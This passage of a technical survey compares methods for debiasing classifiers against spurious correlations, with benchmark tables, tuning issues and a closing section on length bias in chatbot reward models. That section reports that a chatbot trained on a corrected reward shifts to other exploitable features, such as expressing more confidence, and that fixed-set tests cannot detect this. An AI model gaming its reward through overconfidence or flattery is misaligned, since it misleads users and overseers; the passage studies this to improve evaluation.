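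Nguyen and colleagues independently developed nearly the same method and emphasise that the last layer needs samples the network was not trained on. A large network memorises the waterbirds on land in its training set, so their features already lead to the right answer and give little information about the network's errors, which are still visible on new images. In one experiment, they trained the network on 70% of the training data, without attribute labels, then retrained the last layer with group DRO on the remaining 30%, with attribute labels. Limiting group DRO to one layer also reduced its tendency to overfit small groups.

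Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) replaces the attribute labels in the retraining step with the first network's confidence. It holds back part of the training data and retrains the last layer on that part with weights proportional to

$$e^{-\gamma p_b},$$

adjusted for the frequency of each class. The first network acts as the auxiliary classifier, and the main classifier consists of the same network with a new last layer. For probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, a γ of about 3.3 gives a ratio of 19 between the weights. A penalty keeps the new layer close to the old one.

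AFR has higher worst-group accuracy than *Just Train Twice* on Waterbirds (by 3.7 points), CelebA (0.9) and MultiNLI (0.8), but lower on CivilComments (by 0.6). Its average accuracy is also higher on all of these datasets except CivilComments. The improvement is modest, but AFR trains a full network only once, and it avoids the problem of memorised labels by using held-back samples. Both methods are vulnerable to wrong labels, a weakness also seen in the comparison with optimal transport.

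Last-layer methods should work best with pretrained networks, which can recognise many objects before they are trained on the task's data. Sample weights also keep their effect more easily when only one layer is trained than when the whole network is. But a new last layer cannot use a feature that the frozen layers have not learned.

### The approaches side by side

Unless otherwise noted, the third column compares each approach with reweighting by *Just Train Twice* (JTT) or *Learning from Failure* (LfF). Each approach's result comes first.

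| Approach | Knowledge it needs | Comparison | When it should do better than reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts | Same as reweighting | HANS: 68.5% against 68.6% for weights | Some probabilities are extreme |
| Confidence regularisation | Same as reweighting | MultiNLI: 83.9% against 81.4% for weights; HANS: 67.7% against 68.6% | Accuracy on ordinary data has priority |
| Logit correction | Which attribute value goes with which label | bFFHQ: 66.5% against 62.2% (LfF) | The auxiliary classifier is overconfident |
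| CVaR | Size of the smallest group to protect | Waterbirds: 75.9% against 86.7% (JTT) | Nothing is known about the attribute and labels are clean |
| Group DRO | Attribute labels for all training data | CelebA: 89.0% against 89.7% for fixed group weights | Groups differ in difficulty |
| Inferred environments | Same as reweighting | – | The right size of the weights is unknown |
| Clustering | A spurious attribute that shapes the features | Waterbirds: 91.1% against 86.7% (JTT) | The first classifier makes too few training errors |
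| Contrastive pairing | Same as reweighting | CelebA: 88.8% against 81.1% (JTT) | Rare images need to be used more fully |
| Independence penalty | Attribute labels or a suitably limited network | Actions: 59.7% for ReBias against 63.0% (LfF) | Features mix label and attribute; best combined with weights |
| Mixing | Some bias-conflicting samples | bFFHQ: 63.2% against 62.2% (LfF) | Bias-conflicting samples lack variety |
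| Image editing | Pretrained models that can name and edit the attribute | Waterbirds without bias-conflicting training images: 58.3% against 39.9% (LfF) | No bias-conflicting samples exist |
| Gradient extrapolation | Attribute labels for validation | Colored MNIST with true groups: 77.8% against 77.7% for balanced sampling | The flagged set contains many false alarms |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | A small balanced set with attribute labels | Waterbirds: 92.9% against 86.7% (JTT) | A pretrained network already has the right features |
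| Last-layer retraining (AFR) | Attribute labels for validation | Waterbirds: 90.4% against 86.7% (JTT) | As for DFR, but without attribute labels for retraining |

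## Tuning without attribute labels and tests beyond the standard datasets

*Just Train Twice* and *Learning from Failure* train both classifiers without attribute labels, but researchers usually choose settings such as the stopping time *T* or the exponent *q* by worst-group accuracy on validation data with these labels. Liu and colleagues measured how much this step matters by retuning three methods for average validation accuracy and comparing worst-group accuracy on the test set.

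| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| *Learning from Failure* | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| *Just Train Twice* | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Standard training reaches 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA, so every method tuned for average accuracy does worse than it. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because Liu and colleagues also tuned standard training for worst-group accuracy. Still, *Just Train Twice* goes from 14 points above standard training on Waterbirds to 10 points below it when the only change is how the settings are selected.

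Average accuracy is a poor guide for tuning because the worst group is so small. Blond men make up less than 1% of CelebA, so raising the accuracy on them from 40.6% to 81.1% adds only about a third of a percentage point to the average. A setting that achieves this still has a lower average than its rivals if lower accuracy on the other groups reduces the average by slightly more. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for the average typically led to longer training and a weaker penalty on large parameters. Both encourage memorisation, which empties the error set of *Just Train Twice*. On Waterbirds, the method worked well when the auxiliary classifier trained for 40 to 60 epochs, and worse with much less or much more training.

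### How many labelled samples are enough

The validation set can be quite small. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set (119 images), *Just Train Twice* had a worst-group accuracy of 86.9%, about the same as with the full set. With a twentieth, it fell to 76.0%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 82.2% with a twentieth of the validation set (993 faces) and 81.1% with all of it. According to the table caption in Liu and colleagues' paper, the drop was on CelebA, but in the table itself it is on Waterbirds.

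Five percent of the Waterbirds validation set is about 60 images, of which perhaps seven show waterbirds on land. Classifying one more of those seven correctly raises the group's accuracy by 14 percentage points, so the choice of settings depends partly on chance. The reduced CelebA set would contain about nine blond men, so the good result there may also be partly due to luck.

Labelling a hundred or so images is cheap, provided that someone already knows which attribute to label.

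### Choosing settings without the labels

Many papers do not explain how the researchers chose their settings. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) reviewed four methods in *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* and found no stated selection rule for three of them, including *Learning from Failure*. The developers of the fourth balanced their validation set, which requires attribute labels.

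Lee and colleagues propose a score for validation data with the same skew as the training data. If *A* is the accuracy on bias-aligned validation samples and *C* the accuracy on bias-conflicting ones, the Align-Conflict score is their harmonic mean:

$$\mathrm{AC}=\frac{2AC}{A+C}.$$

Suppose 1% of the validation samples are bias-conflicting. A classifier with *A* = 99% and *C* = 40% has an average accuracy of 98.4% and an AC score of 57%. One with *A* = 85% and *C* = 80% has an average accuracy of 85.0% but an AC score of 82%.

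On Waterbirds with 0.5% bias-conflicting images, selecting by the AC score instead of the average raised unbiased accuracy from 60.8% to 66.4%, averaged over nine methods including standard training. On the face dataset bFFHQ, it made almost no difference. The score still needs attribute labels for the validation set, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. If 0.5% of the samples are bias-conflicting, a random validation set of 1,000 contains about five of them, too few to measure *C* precisely.

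Without any attribute labels, researchers can fix the settings in advance, as Nam and colleagues did with *q* = 0.7, but the best values of *q* in later tuning ranged from 0.00001 to 0.5. They can also use Utama and colleagues' rule, which checks the auxiliary classifier's accuracy and confidence on training samples it has not seen. This rule can detect a classifier that has learned too much or too little, but not one that relies on the wrong attribute.

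*BiasEdit* suggests validating on edited images, because editing creates the bias-conflicting samples that ordinary validation data lack. This would work only if the vision-language model identified the right attribute. One could also compute the AC score using the auxiliary classifier's errors in place of attribute labels. But if that classifier had learned the wrong attribute, the error would distort both the weights and the choice of settings.

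### How the selection rule changes the ranking

The main results in *BiasEdit* show how much the selection rule matters by giving the accuracy of the same methods under two rules for choosing a checkpoint, a version of the network saved during training. The first rule takes the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on validation data that has the same mix as the training data. The second takes the one with the highest accuracy on the bias-conflicting test images, a practice that *BiasEdit* attributes to several earlier papers.

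The table shows accuracy on bias-conflicting and bias-aligned test images of dogs and cats. The training data contained no bias-conflicting images. BiasEnsemble extends *Learning from Failure* by making the auxiliary classifier more biased.

| Method | Selected on validation data | Selected on bias-conflicting test images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 20.0% / 97.3% | 25.8% / 93.5% |
| *Learning from Failure* | 30.4% / 83.5% | 54.4% / 59.8% |
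| BiasEnsemble | 40.1% / 71.6% | 74.9% / 39.0% |
| SelecMix | 32.4% / 72.3% | 81.0% / 29.0% |
| *BiasEdit* | 59.0% / 96.9% | 69.0% / 94.4% |

On bias-conflicting images alone, *BiasEdit* ranks first under the first rule and third under the second. SelecMix rises from third to first, with 81.0% accuracy, but its accuracy on bias-aligned images is 29.0%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The selected network has largely reversed the correlation, and reporting only the 81.0% would make this look like a success.

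The ranking still depends on the rule when the two accuracies are averaged. On Waterbirds, SelecMix has the second-highest average of nine methods under the first rule (69.4%) and the lowest under the second (55.8%).

Neither rule is satisfactory. The first is feasible, but the validation set in this experiment contained only bias-aligned images, so the rule could not distinguish a classifier that recognises dogs from one that recognises fur brightness. The second chooses using the test set, so its figures are too optimistic, and nobody could apply it to a classifier about to be deployed.

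### Weaker correlations

Researchers who apply these methods to new data will not know whether the data contain a spurious correlation or how strong it is. Lee and colleagues tested the methods with up to 20% bias-conflicting samples, while earlier experiments had stopped at 5%. They selected all settings by the AC score. The table compares unbiased accuracy for standard training and *Learning from Failure* (LfF).

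| Dataset | 1% conflicting, standard | 1% conflicting, LfF | 20% conflicting, standard | 20% conflicting, LfF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 49.9% | 76.2% | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| bFFHQ | 78.1% | 73.4% | 95.5% | 83.6% |
| Waterbirds | 64.3% | 61.7% | 79.2% | 72.9% |
| Actions (BAR) | 81.4% | 82.1% | 95.1% | 95.6% |

At 20%, *Learning from Failure*, BiasEnsemble and another method with an auxiliary classifier are each worse than standard training on three of the four datasets. The correlation is still harmful at this level, since standard training is 5 to 20 points less accurate on bias-conflicting images than on bias-aligned ones. On bFFHQ, *Learning from Failure* even lowers accuracy on the bias-conflicting images, from 92.9% to 81.4%.

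Using a smaller auxiliary classifier partly fixes the method's poor results on bFFHQ at 1%. The original classifier, a ResNet-18, correctly classified 74% of the bias-conflicting validation images, so it had learned a good deal about age. When Lee and colleagues replaced it with a three-layer network, that figure fell to 57%, and the main classifier's unbiased accuracy rose from 73.4% to 80.5%, higher than with standard training.

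Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, the later version of *Towards Real-world Debiasing*, argue that the benchmarks are unrealistic in a second way. They distinguish the magnitude of a correlation from its prevalence. The magnitude for an attribute value *a* measures how far that value shifts the label probabilities,

$$\rho_a=\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P(y)\,\|\,P(y\mid a)\bigr),$$

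where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. The prevalence is the share of samples whose attribute value has a magnitude above some threshold.

In MultiNLI, the magnitude is roughly 0.4 for pairs that contain a negation word and 0.003 for the rest, so the prevalence at a threshold of 0.1 is only 7%. In Colored MNIST, every colour predicts a digit, so the prevalence is 100%. Kuang and colleagues prove that for an attribute with two values, high prevalence requires the values to be about as common as the labels they go with. Researchers can build a dataset to meet this condition, but collected data rarely meet it. CelebA, for example, has far more men than blond women.

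The auxiliary classifier has no shortcut for samples without a misleading attribute value, so it learns the intended feature from them instead. This unexpectedly lowers their loss and therefore their weight, although they are the best samples for training the main classifier. Kuang and colleagues tried to prevent this by training the auxiliary classifier on images with shuffled patches, as Puli and colleagues had done. The table shows accuracy on balanced test sets.

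| Correlation in the training data | Colored MNIST: standard / LfF / LfF with shuffling | Corrupted CIFAR-10: standard / LfF / LfF with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, for all attribute values | 53.4% / 64.6% / 68.0% | 35.4% / 39.0% / 41.5% |
| Strong, for few values | 89.8% / 63.3% / 89.1% | 65.1% / 54.1% / 63.0% |
| Weak, for few values | 91.7% / 69.7% / 91.1% | 64.3% / 55.4% / 62.7% |
| None | 94.1% / 70.2% / 93.2% | 67.9% / 52.0% / 57.3% |

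*Learning from Failure* helps only in the first row, which matches the usual benchmarks. In the other rows it loses between 9 and 27 points. Shuffling recovers most of the loss on Colored MNIST, but in the last three rows the result with shuffling never exceeds standard training. The size of the loss is uncertain, because *Learning from Failure* lost less than three points when Zhao, Chen and colleagues trained it on Colored MNIST without a correlation.

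On collected data, Kuang and colleagues found that *Just Train Twice* raised worst-group accuracy from 45.6% to 73.1% on CelebA and from 50.9% to 59.5% on CivilComments, but lowered it from 76.4% to 73.0% on MultiNLI. Liu and colleagues had found a gain of almost five points on MultiNLI, but from a much lower starting point of 67.9%. Together with the negligible difference in *UNMASK*, these results make it doubtful that the method improves on well-tuned standard training for MultiNLI.

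### Twelve methods in one codebase

Sarridis and colleagues built VB-Mitigator to settle such disagreements by comparing methods under the same conditions, but their results show how hard this is. On Waterbirds, *Learning from Failure* had a worst-group accuracy of 94.4% and *Just Train Twice* 90.9%, the reverse of Liu and colleagues' ranking. Group DRO reached only 66.4%, 25 points lower than in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

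Ten of the twelve methods exceeded 90% on Waterbirds, including one that used neither an auxiliary classifier nor attribute labels. Standard training may therefore have done well in this setup too, but the comparison doesn't include it. On CelebA, *Just Train Twice* scored 74.7%, compared with 58.6% for *Learning from Failure*. Sarridis and colleagues used the original papers' settings, which may not suit these networks and learning rates.

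Their test on ImageNet-9, a set of photographs of nine kinds of object, is more informative about natural correlations because nobody added the correlations deliberately. They measured how much accuracy each method loses when the test images show the object in front of a background from a random class. *Learning from Failure* and *Just Train Twice*, which both rely on an auxiliary classifier's errors, lost 12.9 and 11.6 points. Spectral decoupling lost less, 9.2 points, although it only penalises large network outputs and involves no guess about the bias. MAVias lost the least, 7.3 points. It uses pretrained models to describe the images in words, then discourages the classifier from relying on whatever is irrelevant to the class.

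### Several spurious attributes at once

The weights are much harder to get right when two attributes are spuriously correlated with the label. Suppose each attribute matches the label 95% of the time, independently of the other once the label is known. In a two-label dataset of 10,000 samples, both attributes are misleading for only about 25. Removing both correlations would require giving these samples 19² = 361 times the weight of samples where both attributes match. Weights based on the first attribute alone leave the second matching the label 95% of the time, so the model may switch to relying on the second, as seen in Multi-Color MNIST.

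In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in photographs. They trained networks on versions of ImageNet-9 whose images contained telltale backgrounds, watermarks or both, then tested them with random backgrounds and watermarks. Training with the backgrounds alone harmed accuracy most, and training with the watermarks alone harmed it much less. Training with both fell in between, apparently because the network relied partly on the watermarks instead of the background. Removing only the watermarks could therefore make the network depend more on the background, which harms accuracy more.

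Zhao and colleagues infer this from separately trained networks, not from removing a shortcut and observing how the network changes. They also cite a 2023 study of UrbanCars that gives more direct evidence that mitigating one shortcut amplifies others.

In the UrbanCars comparison by Sarridis and colleagues, MAVias reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8% without attribute labels, compared with 72.5% for *Just Train Twice*. A method that uses these labels to train a separate output layer for each attribute value reached 86.1%. Group DRO also uses the labels but reached only 20.0%, with a standard deviation of 14 points, so labels are not enough for high accuracy if training is unstable.

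*BiasEdit* reports a similar experiment with CelebA faces, where being female and being young were both correlated with smiling. *Learning from Failure* raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 51.1%, but accuracy on data with the same mix of groups as the training set fell from 96.6% to 62.2%. BiasEnsemble was worse than standard training on both measures. Editing the images for both attributes raised worst-group accuracy to 63.4% and left accuracy on the training mix at 96.5%.

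### Emotions in speech

Most tests of these methods use photographs or short texts. In *EMO-Debias*, Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025) applied thirteen methods to speech recordings, where the task is to recognise the speaker's emotions and the spurious attribute is gender. They skewed two collections so that, for each emotion, one gender had 20 times as many training recordings as the other. In the podcast recordings, for instance, most angry speakers were men and most sad speakers were women.

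For two pretrained speech networks, WavLM and XLSR, the table shows the difference between men and women in the share of each emotion's recordings that the classifier recognises, combined over all emotions. The F1 score for emotion recognition is in brackets. CREMA-D contains recordings of actors.

| Recordings and network | Standard training | *Learning from Failure* | Weights from gender labels |
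|---|---|---|---|
| Podcasts, WavLM | 0.19 (0.43) | 0.18 (0.42) | 0.08 (0.37) |
| Podcasts, XLSR | 0.18 (0.41) | 0.14 (0.39) | 0.07 (0.36) |
| CREMA-D, WavLM | 0.28 (0.65) | 0.27 (0.66) | 0.17 (0.65) |
| CREMA-D, XLSR | 0.25 (0.68) | 0.25 (0.67) | 0.14 (0.67) |

Lin and colleagues count *Learning from Failure* among the most robust methods because it rarely makes anything worse. But it hardly narrows the gap in three of the four cases, while weights based on the true gender labels narrow it by at least 0.11 in all four. The label-based weights lower F1 by five or six points on the podcasts and hardly at all on CREMA-D.

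The auxiliary classifier probably fails here because gender predicts the label too weakly. On the podcasts, knowing the gender narrows eight emotions to about four, so a classifier has to learn to recognize the emotion itself to reduce its loss. Its errors then include many recordings that are just hard to classify.

### Reward models that prefer long answers

Developers of chatbots often use a *reward model*, a network that scores answers. They train it on pairs of answers for which people have marked the better one, then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. If *r* is the score, *y*<sup>+</sup> the preferred answer to a prompt *x* and *y*<sup>−</sup> the other one, the loss for a pair is

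$$-\log\sigma\bigl(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\bigr),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability. A reward model is therefore a classifier of pairs, and the length of an answer can act as a spurious attribute.

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites measurements showing that people preferred the longer answer in 56–63% of pairs in open datasets. This correlation is weak compared with those in the image benchmarks. A length-only auxiliary classifier with accurate probabilities would give the bias-conflicting pairs only 1.3 to 1.7 times the weight of the others. Reward models nevertheless learn a strong dependence on length from this mild preference.

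Most work on this problem does not reweight samples. Researchers model the bias and then separate it from the score or penalise it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, describe the typical correction as estimating how strongly the score depends on a feature φ, such as length, and subtracting that part:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-g\,\varphi(x,y).$$

Here *g* is the coefficient of φ in a linear regression of the score on several such features. On the answers used for the regression, the correction removes the dependence on length and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. But the chatbot will then write different answers, chosen to score highly under the new rule.

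Lamparth and colleagues trained a language model with three billion parameters to maximise a reward model's score minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens (pieces of words). The penalty shortened the answers as intended. It also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy remained at their original levels, so the penalty caused these changes, not the training itself.

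Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution* and prove that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot detect it. A correction that works, one that shifts the bias to another feature and one that overcorrects can all produce identical results on such a set, even if the true quality of every answer is known. None of the 30 published works they surveyed included enough evidence to tell these cases apart. They recommend optimising against the corrected reward with at least two language models, then checking the resulting answers for length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness.

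Wang and colleagues do reweight the training pairs, although without an auxiliary classifier. They estimate how giving a pair more weight would change the reward model's loss on a benchmark. To do this, they sample many slightly different versions of the trained network and compute the *susceptibility*,

$$\chi=-\mathrm{Cov}\bigl[\phi,\;\ell-L\bigr],$$

where φ is the loss on the benchmark, ℓ the loss on the training pair and *L* the average training loss. If versions with a low loss on the pair also tend to have a low loss on the benchmark, χ is negative, and more weight on the pair should improve the benchmark result. Wang and colleagues then specify the changes they want on several parts of the benchmark, solve for weights that should produce them and train the reward model again.

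The benchmark, RM-Bench, has an Easy part, where the better answer is longer or more elaborately formatted, and a Hard part, where the worse answer has those features. The two parts correspond to bias-aligned and bias-conflicting samples. The target was a higher loss on the Easy part and a lower loss on the Hard part. For a reward model with nine billion parameters, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the Hard part and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the Easy part. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 66.4% compared with 66.9%.

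A finer target, which treated subjects such as chat, code and mathematics separately, gave a smaller gain on the Hard part (to 52.6%) but raised overall accuracy to 68.6%. It also lowered the score on RewardBench 2, a second benchmark, by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 points for the simpler target.

Weighting training pairs has practical advantages over correcting the score. Each weight belongs to one pair, so Wang and colleagues could trace a loss of accuracy on safety questions to a small class of pairs, which they confirmed with an ablation. Weights computed for the nine-billion-parameter model also worked for a smaller and a larger model of the same family, and partly for a model from another family.

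RM-Bench substitutes for the attribute labels here, since its creators wrote every answer in several styles and recorded the style of each version. The method therefore needs a benchmark for each bias it should correct. Both benchmarks also consist of fixed sets of answers, so by the argument of Lamparth and colleagues, one cannot tell from these accuracies whether a chatbot trained with the new reward model would write better answers or exploit a feature other than length.
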